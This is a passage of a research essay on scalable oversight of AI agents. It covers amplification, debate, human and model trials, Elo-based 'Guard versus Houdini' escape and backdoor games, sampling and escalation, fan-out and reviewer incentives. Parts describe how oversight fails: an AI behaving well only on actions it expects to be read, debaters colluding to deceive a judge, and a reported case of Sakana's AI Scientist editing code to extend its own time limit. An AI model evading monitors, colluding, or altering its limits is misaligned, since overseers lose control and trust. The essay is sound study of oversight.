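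Article 14 doesn't require anyone to read every output, so it doesn't require the impossible in the way critics sometimes suggest. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify how well an overseer must understand the system or how much time she needs. A provider could supply a monitoring screen, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and the overseer might still approve everything. Judging by the cell-sorting experiment, the warning would probably have little effect while the system's advice was on the screen.

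### How much review there was before

Defenders of human oversight can reply that critics hold AI oversight to a standard human organisations never met, because people never read everything they were responsible for. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers commented on only about 39% of changes even before the order to double output, and about one change in nine had no human review. Managers have always signed off on work they hadn't read, relying on tests, their knowledge of whom they could trust, and the ability to undo mistakes.

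The reply works against the view that oversight requires reading every line. But in the past, at least one person understood an unread change, because a person had written it. If an agent writes the change and nobody reads it, there may be no one who understands it. The human author was also accountable for the change, and accountability affects how carefully people work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked the machine's advice more and showed less automation bias. This is a reason to keep people responsible for AI work, provided they have enough time to check it.

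### Redesigning review

Another reply is that the evidence counts only against having a person approve a long series of small items. The same users who reject 3% of commands reject 39% of plans. Users surely reject some plans over taste rather than safety, but the higher rate suggests that people engage more when they review a whole task.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many changes of this kind. A reviewer could write down her own verdict before seeing the AI's recommendation. Employers could rotate staff, have them do some tasks without AI, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Planting errors would also make faults less rare, much as Wolfe's group did for its luggage searchers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

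Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" to test directly for nominal oversight. Independent experts would select a piece of AI research work and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain its design, behaviour and results without help from an AI. For every important aspect, at least one of those people would have to give an adequate answer. If nobody could, the company would have to hold back any release that depends on the work until somebody understood it. The experts would examine only a sample, so the amount of auditing need not grow with output.

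No AI company has tried this, and the authors acknowledge that their grading standards are immature. It would also face the limit that critics first raised, because people need time to understand work well enough to explain it. A company that wanted to pass reliably would have to keep its agents' output within what its staff could learn. The limit would be tighter if auditors demanded deeper explanations. A team can learn the design of a 600-line change much faster than it can read every line, but its explanation of the design might omit that login sessions now last thirty days.

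## The view that a slow judge can be extended by splitting the work

A reviewer who has no time to read 600 lines may still have time to answer a few questions about them, if something she can trust answers the rest. Since 2018 several AI researchers have tried to build oversight on this idea by splitting the work into pieces and giving most of them to AI systems. The two best-known methods are amplification, in which a person asks AI assistants for help, and debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

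### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, wanted to train AI systems for tasks that no single person can do or judge, such as managing the security of a large computer network. Their method, iterated amplification, needs a person, H, and a model, X:

1. H receives a question and thinks of smaller questions that would help her answer it.
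2. Copies of X answer the smaller questions.
3. H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Engineers train X to give that answer directly when it receives the original question.
5. H starts again with the improved X.

Amplify^H(X) denotes the person, H, working with her assistants, which are copies of X. Each round trains X to imitate this combined system. At the start X answers at random, so H is effectively alone and X learns to answer only what she can answer unaided. Once X can do that, H can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them, and X learns to answer those too.

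Suppose the programmer wants to know whether the agent's change to the website is safe to publish. She asks one assistant which lines do more than rename a function, and it finds the new session length. She asks another which pages rely on that setting, and it finds that the customers' account pages do. She now has to keep two short facts in mind instead of eleven files, so splitting the work eases the limits on both working memory and reading speed. But the method works only if she asks the right questions and the assistants answer correctly.

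If H asks ten smaller questions each time and X imitates her perfectly, its answer after five rounds is equivalent to the combined work of 11,111 people (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000). *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the theoretical limit as a massive tree of people consulting each other. The method doesn't require hiring these people, because each round adds only one layer of questions. Christiano and his colleagues save more of H's time by training a second model to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers.

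Christiano and his colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. A short program took the person's place. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. So the training can work without anyone supplying the right answers. Christiano and his colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

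### High- and low-bandwidth oversight

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the AI researcher William Saunders distinguishes two views on how much the person at each point of the tree should be allowed to see. He thinks readers of Christiano's work tend to confuse them. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day for each question and can read as much of the material as she has time for. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only very short inputs from a fixed set. She can pass longer material to copies of herself, but she doesn't look at it.

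Showing each copy of an overseer less text offers some protection, because a long enough text might contain something that turns her against her task, such as blackmail or a misleading philosophical argument. An affected copy could then pass it on to the others. If one copy in 100,000 were affected, a tree that consulted a million copies would contain ten affected ones on average, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 22,000.

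If inputs are short, other people can check in advance how the overseer responds to every possible one. An input of 20 bits has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible values. At ten seconds each, one person could go through them all in about 2,900 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. A table of the overseer's responses could even replace her. By Shannon's estimate, 1,000 bits is only about 200 words of English, but an input of that length has about 10³⁰¹ possible values, far more than anyone could check.

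Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs (about 27 bits) would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits) probably unsafe. Saunders translates these into 10 and 38 words of typical English, although assuming one bit per character gives about half as many. One person would need about 139 years to go through 10⁸ cases at ten seconds each, so a large organisation could do it.

Checking every input doesn't guarantee that the whole tree behaves well. Saunders gives the example of an assistant that splits "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" Both smaller questions look harmless, but the assistant would pursue its own approximate idea of the user's values, which may be wrong, instead of doing what the user asked.

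### Whether a narrow overseer would be too weak

Critics doubt that an AI system trained this way could compete with others. People know many things that they can use only when they see a task whole. For example, a translator who reads a full paragraph can tell that a sentence is sarcastic, but might miss it if she saw only three words at a time. A low-bandwidth overseer cannot use such knowledge, so somebody must first work out the reasoning explicitly. Saunders, following the researcher Wei Dai, says the AI would then no longer be learning to reason from people in the ordinary sense. If the result is much weaker than an AI system trained without these restrictions, companies will probably use the stronger one.

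Christiano accepts that the overseer would do some tasks, including translation, worse than an ordinary person, but replies that she could use outside help, such as human translators, if she works out how to do so safely. He also thinks that a tree of small questions can recover much of what a person sees in a single glance. For example, someone can argue that a picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then that an ear is pointed because two lines meet at about 60 degrees, and so on down to the colour of a single pixel. Christiano played three rounds of a game like this and found that the honest side could win quite easily. Three rounds are too few to show much, and the players could see the whole picture while they decided what to say about its parts.

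A more modest reply is to use high-bandwidth oversight for limited tasks and a limited time, while researchers look for something more secure. Saunders thinks this is possible, but he became more nervous about Christiano's approach once he realised it was meant to rely on the low-bandwidth version.

### Debate

Debate differs from amplification in that an opponent trying to win, rather than the person, decides which questions to ask. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems on a zero-sum game. Both systems see a question and give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A person judges which system gave the most true and useful information.

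Suppose the case for a change to a program rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for five levels. The tree of claims has 10⁵ = 100,000 endpoints, and the judge would need 833 hours to check them at thirty seconds each. In a debate, the opponent chooses one of the ten claims to dispute at each level, so the judge follows a single path of five steps, which takes two and a half minutes. The opponent's five choices give her 5 × log₂ 10 = 16.6 bits of information about where to look, and a reviewer spends most of her time finding where to look.

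Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe such a path. One AI system has written a large change to a program and claims that it works:

1. The opponent says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function step by step and says that the value is right.
3. The opponent disputes one step, in which the function uses code from a library, and says that the library does not behave as the author claims.
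4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The opponent says that the live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

The judge looks up the version number and decides. She has checked only one of the 100,000 endpoints, relying on the opponent to have picked the weakest point he could find. A good author can defend a correct change wherever the opponent attacks, but if the change is faulty, the opponent needs only one path that leads to a fault.

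Irving and his colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. A judge who can only check finished answers can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if they take an enormous number of steps. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

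Counting prime numbers shows how this works. One debater, Alice, states how many primes there are among the first million or so numbers (2²⁰), and how many of them are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue. After 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

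Irving and colleagues tested debate on a small scale with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only a few pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns revealing the six pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these debates, the dishonest player had to name its false digit at the start. Without this rule, the judge's accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. An overseer who uses debate should therefore make both sides commit to their answers early.

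### What debate assumes

The digits experiment met several conditions that may not hold elsewhere:

- Lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim, and say that only experiments can show where it is true. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether it holds for statements that are not easy to check.
- The judge gets the last step right. People tend to accept an argument when they already agree with its conclusion, and a better debater may also be a better persuader.
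- The evidence is genuine. The players could not fake a pixel, and two debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin toss that the judge will never see.
- The debaters compete. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge instead.

Debate also assumes that an honest opponent can find the flaw in a false argument. This assumption has caused debate's supporters the most trouble.

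### Flaws that neither side can find

Around 2020 Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, and her colleagues had people debate difficult physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument in which some step had to be wrong, but the honest debater couldn't tell which. Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Large numbers provide an example. A computer can quickly establish that a number is not prime without finding its factors, but if the number is the product of two very large primes, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find them. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. Both debaters know that one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which. If Bob picks a range at random, he has about one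 chance in ten of being right, and Alice then splits that range into ten more. Over five levels, his chance of picking the right range every time is about 1 in 100,000. Otherwise, the judge sees him attack true claims and lose.

One solution is to give up splitting. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. In the earlier example, that means all 100,000 endpoints, even if the judge reads only a few.

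In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, now only estimates how probable each one is instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a claim whose probability he got wrong and say whether his estimate was too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong.

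In the example, Bob gives each of the ten claims a probability of 90% and says that exactly one of them is false, so the number is not prime. Suppose that Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

On average she gains nothing, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that Bob can keep any dishonest prover's average gain over many questions close to zero, using computation comparable to hers.

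The cost falls on honest provers. If an argument needs all ten of its claims to be true, Bob can sink it by doubting each one slightly. The theorem therefore promises an honest prover victory only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if changing the answers to its claims, each with a probability of at most ε, changes the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Small values of ρ are better:

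- An argument that needs ten claims to be true has ρ = 10. If each is false 1% of the time and never two at once, the conclusion fails 10% of the time.
- Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. For five levels, this is 1/4,096 if ρ is 4 and one millionth if ρ is 10. Training on such small rewards would be hard. Bob's computation also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the proof as it stands is practical only for narrow trees.

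The method rejects even a correct argument if no stable one exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, since the method cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. In exchange for that safety, a company would discard good work. The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly.

### Early trials with people

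Ought, a research non-profit, set out in 2018 to learn whether people can split real tasks. It called the idea factored cognition, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as a person breaking a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. In one trial, programmers worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes each, leaving notes and code for the next person. Ought later moved from having people produce answers in pieces to having them evaluate answers in pieces, then turned to building an AI research assistant. It never established how wide a range of tasks people can split this way.

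OpenAI ran the largest early test in 2021, when it trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained. The books used in training averaged more than 100,000 words, or about seven hours of reading at Brysbaert's average speed. The people supervising the training could judge a single step without reading the book.

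To test the result, OpenAI had people read forty popular books published in 2020 and rate the model's summaries on a seven-point scale. Summaries written by people average about a 6. The best model got a 6 only 5% of the time and a 5 about 15% of the time. The project met its main aim, which was for people to train a model to do a task they had no time to check as a whole, but the summaries often read like lists of events rather than accounts of a story.

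Human judges had mixed success with debate. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people difficult questions about a long text, too little time to read it, and arguments that other people had written for opposing answers. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, even when each side could reply to the other.

Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges could see only the quotations from the text that the debaters chose to show them. After a debate between two people, the judges picked the right answer 84% of the time. When they instead questioned a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time. The debates were also about a third shorter than the questioning sessions.

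In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a text that the human judges could not see. The judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. In the same year Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested models as judges. These judges did clearly better with a debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

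These experiments hide the text from the judge as a substitute for a difference in ability. Irving and colleagues suggested this in 2018, when few AI systems were better than people at anything worth debating. The substitution is imperfect because the programmer can open all eleven files but may not understand them. A quotation settles a dispute for someone who cannot see the text, but it may not help someone who has read it and missed the point.

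Any way of splitting the work also has to beat a simpler method, in which a person chats with the model. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who chatted with an unreliable model while answering difficult questions did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it.

### Tasks that resisted splitting

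A common difficulty, seen in the book summaries, is that a remark in the second chapter may matter only because of something in the thirtieth, and whoever summarises the second chapter has no reason to keep it. The danger in the agent's change likewise comes from two files in combination. The long runs of reasonable decisions that Foster described are harder still, because no single piece contains a fault.

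Other tasks require knowledge that no one helper has time to acquire. Saunders asks whether people who don't know the material could solve a textbook mathematics problem if each had only fifteen minutes with the book. Someone has to understand the chapter before they can ask useful questions about it.

Hubinger adds that difficult problems may need flashes of insight, which a tree of people may not be able to reproduce. If so, amplified systems would be safe but not very useful for the work people most want from advanced AI. This is less of a problem for oversight than for invention, since an overseer has to judge an idea but doesn't need to come up with it.

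The physics debates failed for a different reason. People could easily split the arguments, but they couldn't tell which of the many pieces was wrong. Splitting seems to work best when someone can check each piece without the others, as with prime numbers, pixels and quotations.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight holds up as the gap between overseer and AI widens. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They rated the models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. In a game that depends only on rating, the weaker player's chance of winning is:

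p = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A gap of 400 points therefore gives the weaker player 1 chance in 11. Skill at a particular game can grow faster or slower than general ability, so Engels and colleagues fitted a line for each role in each game. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points stronger in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success | Success by guessing |
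|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | judge which debater is right | 51.7% | 50% |
| Mafia | find the one hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% | close to zero |
| Backdoor Code | detect a fault planted in a program | 10.0% | close to zero |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% | close to zero |

Debate's judges would do hardly better than a coin toss, even though debate looks much better than the rest. More encouragingly, stronger judges were more accurate in the main debate test, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them.

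The estimates already allow for splitting the oversight into stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose that the Houdini is 400 points stronger and that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. If neither role has an advantage, one stage succeeds 9.1% of the time. Two stages of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only 5.8% of the time. If the game gives the Guard an advantage of 400 points, one stage succeeds 50% of the time, two succeed 58%, and four succeed 52%. Splitting therefore helps only if the overseer starts with an advantage, and too many stages lower the chance of success again.

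All the players were language models from early 2025 or earlier, and they deceived because they were instructed to. Many of the planted faults would have been obvious to a person. The figures are better evidence of how success changes with the gap than of how often a human overseer would fail today.

Google DeepMind tested people on a practical task. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had them check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each one, and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. People judged only the 280 sentences on which it was least confident, and the researchers accepted its verdict on the rest:

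| Who judged | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 hardest sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People were more accurate than the AI on those 280 sentences (71.3% to 60.5%), although they were less accurate overall. When they saw only the AI's searches and quotations, individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. When they also saw its reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy reached 86% where the AI was right but dropped significantly where it was wrong. The AI's splitting of the work helped find evidence, and people did better when they drew the conclusion themselves.

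Jain and colleagues also tried a brief form of debate, in which people saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This neither misled nor helped them, perhaps because they ignored the arguments. The arguments appeared all at once, so neither side could challenge the other's weak points, which is supposed to be the strength of debate.

In a later round, people with more practice averaged 82.7% accuracy on all the sentences without help, and showing them the AI's evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate on the hardest sentences than no help at all.

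*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) explains that combining the judgements of people and AI systems works only if they make different mistakes and someone can make use of the difference. The difference may be small. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that simply combining the two improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have added at most 8.9 points.

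## The view that scarce attention can be spent where it counts

An overseer can split the work to judge more of it with the same effort, or she could leave most of it unread and choose carefully what to read. Herbert Simon argued in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). People therefore have to divide their attention efficiently among the many things that could take it up. On this view, an overseer who reads only 2% of an agent's work may be doing her job well if she chooses the right 2%.

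### A budget for each action

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris argues that the number of actions an AI system takes matters more for oversight than the case people often imagine, in which the system is so capable that nobody could understand what it does. People could understand any one action if they spent long enough on it, but they don't have time to do this for all of them. He expects much of the danger to come from early powerful systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that people would fail to understand a dangerous action by such a system if they spent a whole project's budget on examining it, but they easily might fail in the few minutes they can actually spare.

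Shlegeris calls this allowance the per-action oversight budget. The programmer with three agents receives 60 changes a day and has 400 minutes to review them. She can spend 6 minutes and 40 seconds on each, or 20 minutes on a third of them. If a fault takes 15 minutes to find, she will always miss it if she reviews every change, but will find it a third of the time if she reviews fewer changes for longer.

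The same choice arises when developers use people's judgements, called labels, to train a model. With 1,000 hours of labour, a company can buy 60,000 one-minute labels or 1,000 one-hour labels. Suppose that each label is a verdict of "good" or "bad" and that half the actions are bad:

- If the one-hour labels are right 95% of the time, they carry 0.71 bits each, or about 710 bits in total.
- If the one-minute labels are right 60% of the time, they carry only 0.029 bits each, but there are so many that they total about 1,740 bits.
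- If the one-minute labels are right 55% of the time, the total drops to about 430 bits.

So which plan is better depends on small differences in the quality of the one-minute labels. The calculation also assumes that labellers make mistakes at random. If they consistently miss faults that take more than a minute to see, collecting more one-minute labels will only train the model to accept those faults.

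Shlegeris adds that the best mix depends on sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each example. He suggests that if larger models learn more from each example, developers may do best with far fewer and far more expensive labels than they use today, and he asks for research on this.

### What a random sample catches

The simplest way to stretch a budget is to review actions at random. Suppose an overseer looks at 2% of an agent's actions and recognises half of the bad ones she sees. Her chance of catching any particular bad action is 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%. If the agent takes n bad actions and her chances of catching them are independent, she catches at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

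| Bad actions | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Sampling works well for faults that recur. If an agent writes the same insecure code in 300 changes, the overseer will probably find one, and she can then search for the rest and correct the agent. But on average 99 will get through before she catches the first, so the company has to be able to tolerate or undo them.

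If an agent deletes the customer database once, the reviewer has a 1% chance of catching it, and by then the data may be gone. Reviewing every action would raise that chance to only 50%, because she recognises only half of the harmful actions she sees.

Independence is a generous assumption, because she may miss the same kind of fault every time. Suppose she always recognises half of all kinds of fault and never recognises the rest. If the agent commits one kind of fault a hundred times, her chance of catching it at least once is 43% instead of 63%, and more repetitions can never raise it above 50%. A second reviewer with different blind spots would help her more than a larger sample. Her catch rate will probably also fall as faults become rarer, as it did for Wolfe's luggage searchers. She also has to choose her sample unpredictably, because an AI system that could tell which actions she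 would read might behave well only on those.

### Escalation and prior approval

An overseer can do much better than chance with escalation, in which a rule or an automatic check selects the cases she reviews. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them bad, and a check flags nine of the ten along with 2% of the harmless ones. The overseer receives 209 cases, about as many as in a 2% random sample. If she recognises half of the bad actions she sees, she catches 4.5 of the ten on average, compared with 0.1 if she reviewed the random sample. Bad actions also make up one in 23 of her cases instead of one in 1,000, which should make them easier to notice.

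Foster describes an escalation policy as weighing the cost of interrupting a person against the risk of letting the agent go ahead. Suppose an interruption costs $10 of someone's time. A one in 10,000 chance of destroying data worth $1 million has an expected cost of $100, so the agent should ask. A one in 100 chance of a $50 display fault has an expected cost of 50 cents, so the agent should carry on. The hard part is estimating the probabilities, especially if the agent has to do it itself.

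The company can require a person's approval before the agent takes an action that nobody can undo. This addresses the single disastrous action that sampling misses, but the agent sits idle until someone answers. Shlegeris distinguishes this problem, in which judgements come too late, from the problem of having too few judgements. Approval also works only if the person examines the request, which most of Anthropic's testers evidently did not.

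The overseer now depends on whatever flags actions for her. In the example, she never sees the tenth bad action. If she tested the check by reading a random 200 of the 9,791 unflagged actions, she would have a 2% chance of including it. Rules have a similar weakness, because they cover only what the people who wrote them foresaw. A rule that agents must ask before deleting data would not have stopped the thirty-day login session.

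An agent may also tamper with the trigger. Passi and Singh recount a test of Sakana AI's AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments on its own. Users could set a time limit after which it was supposed to stop and report. When its experiments ran over the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of shortening the experiments. Foster recommends enforcing important rules outside the agent, in a small trusted program that blocks any forbidden action the agent proposes. Engineers can verify a small program more easily than an agent.

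Google DeepMind's 2025 fact-checking study in effect tested escalation, since people judged only the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, but only about 111 of those were among the 280, so more than half of its errors never reached a person. Even perfect human judges could have raised overall accuracy only from 87.7% to 93.5%.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) used an online fact-checking experiment to design policies under which an AI decides some cases alone and assists people with others. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own judgement, and they made less effort when the AI seemed confident. This supports the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues that reviewers write down their own verdict before they see the AI's.

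### How many machines one person can supervise

Escalation also requires that someone is free when a case arrives. Researchers who study robots have a formula for how many machines one person can look after. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined neglect time as how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is, roughly, how long a person needs to get it working properly again. The number of robots she can handle, called fan-out, is:

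fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a robot can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, fan-out is 24 ÷ 4 = 6. The supervisor spends 4 minutes on each of the other five robots and returns to the first just as its 20 minutes run out. The programmer's agent also works for 20 minutes, but she needs 20 minutes to read its change, so she can keep up with only two such agents.

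Faster robots do not increase the amount of work she can supervise. If the robots finish the same work in 10 minutes instead of 20, fan-out falls to 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5. She still deals with one robot every four minutes, or fifteen an hour, so the total amount of work stays the same. To increase that total, she would have to spend less time on each interaction or give the robots longer tasks that they can finish unaided.

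Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea in 2004 with simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. Each person had 18 robots available, and the researchers counted how many were active on average:

| What the robot does at an obstacle | Fan-out, many obstacles | Fan-out, fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a way round | 5.11 | 9.09 |

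More capable robots and easier mazes both raised fan-out, as the formula predicts. In another test, making the bouncing robots five times as fast cut fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving robots alone until they got stuck, but the figures were too high because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it. They had more success measuring how long robots worked between commands.

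*Plan or not* (2014), a study of search and rescue, reported lower fan-outs, 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not.

The simple formula tends to promise too much because it treats interaction time as fixed. Olsen and Wood divide that time into four parts: seeing which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows. The formula also assumes that robots never need help at the same moment. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends waiting:

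fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of four minutes, the supervisor in the example can handle 20 ÷ 8 + 1 = 3.5 robots instead of six. A robot may wait because she is busy with another one, or because she has lost track of the situation and not noticed that it needs her. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations of unmanned aircraft, including these waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and lost awareness was the main cause. In their case closest to escalation, a highly automated arrangement where the operator managed only exceptions, capacity still fell by 36%. They also cite studies in which people's performance declined significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Six robots would keep the supervisor busy all the time, so staying within 70% would limit her to four.

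False alarms reduce the number further. Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the standard fan-out formula ignores them. In the escalation example, 200 of the 209 flagged cases are false alarms, which would take up nearly all of the overseer's time.

Recent robot research still relies on such estimates. *FleetScape* (2026) used the formula to choose fleet sizes for a study in which people supervised drones. In preliminary tests, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were five-second take-offs and the rest took roughly 38 to 51 seconds, so the formula allows about nine to twelve drones. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often one robot needed help with each of four tasks and calculated that ten robots would occupy an operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of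 the time. This estimate doesn't show how many robots would need help at once or how long they would wait.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) proposes giving many robots in a swarm the same order, which can save their supervisor time. She could likewise send one instruction to ten coding agents, but this wouldn't save her time reviewing their work, because each agent would return a different change for her to understand.

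### Paying people to watch a reliable machine

All these calculations assume that the overseer is trying. In Olsen and Wood's first tests, some of the paid students just waited for the time to run out, and fan-out rose only when the researchers turned the trials into races with cash prizes. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argued that this problem gets worse as AI improves. Checking work that is almost always correct takes effort, and the pay needed to make that effort worthwhile rises as errors become rarer. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

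Suppose that checking an item properly costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort, and that she then corrects half of the AI's errors. Her employer cannot see whether she makes the effort, so he pays her for each final answer that turns out to be right. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, her effort raises the chance of a right answer by only half a percentage point. To make that worth $1 to her, he has to offer $200 per right answer:

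| AI's error rate | Gain from checking | Pay needed per right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | $20 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | $200 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | $2,000 |

He would have to pay this for nearly every item, since nearly all the answers are right whether she checks them or not. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that more elaborate schemes don't solve the problem if they base pay only on whether the final answers are right. The required pay grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

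Their solution is to plant errors. An employer could make the AI give a wrong answer on 5% of items and pay the reviewer $40 for each planted error he corrects. If the reviewer corrects half of them, the employer pays on 2.5% of items, an average of $1 per item, however reliable the AI is. If the employer instead paid only for the AI's real errors, and the AI made them on 0.1% of items, the bounty would have to be $2,000 to average the same $1. A reviewer who checked twenty items a day and corrected half the errors would earn that bounty about once every hundred working days.

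Planted errors work only if reviewers can't recognise them without checking. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI made and people later corrected. They tested their method on real data but with simulated reviewers, who care only about money and effort and know the AI's exact error rate. Real reviewers may also care about their patients or their reputation, which would make them cheaper to motivate than the model implies. Real reviewers may also misjudge how good the AI is, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that such misjudgement affects whether a better AI improves the joint results.

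Attention that people save may also cost them skill. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models the share of cases that people must work on themselves to stay able to take over:

share = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from dealing with failures, and γ is how fast their skill fades. If they learn ten times as fast as they forget, the share is 50% when the AI fails one time in ten and 91% when it fails one time in a hundred. For radiology, the model gives a share of more than nine cases in ten, which would cancel most of the saving from using AI. The formula assumes people learn nothing from checking correct output. If they learn something, the share is smaller, but it still rises as the AI improves unless people learn as much from checking a correct answer as from diagnosing a failure.

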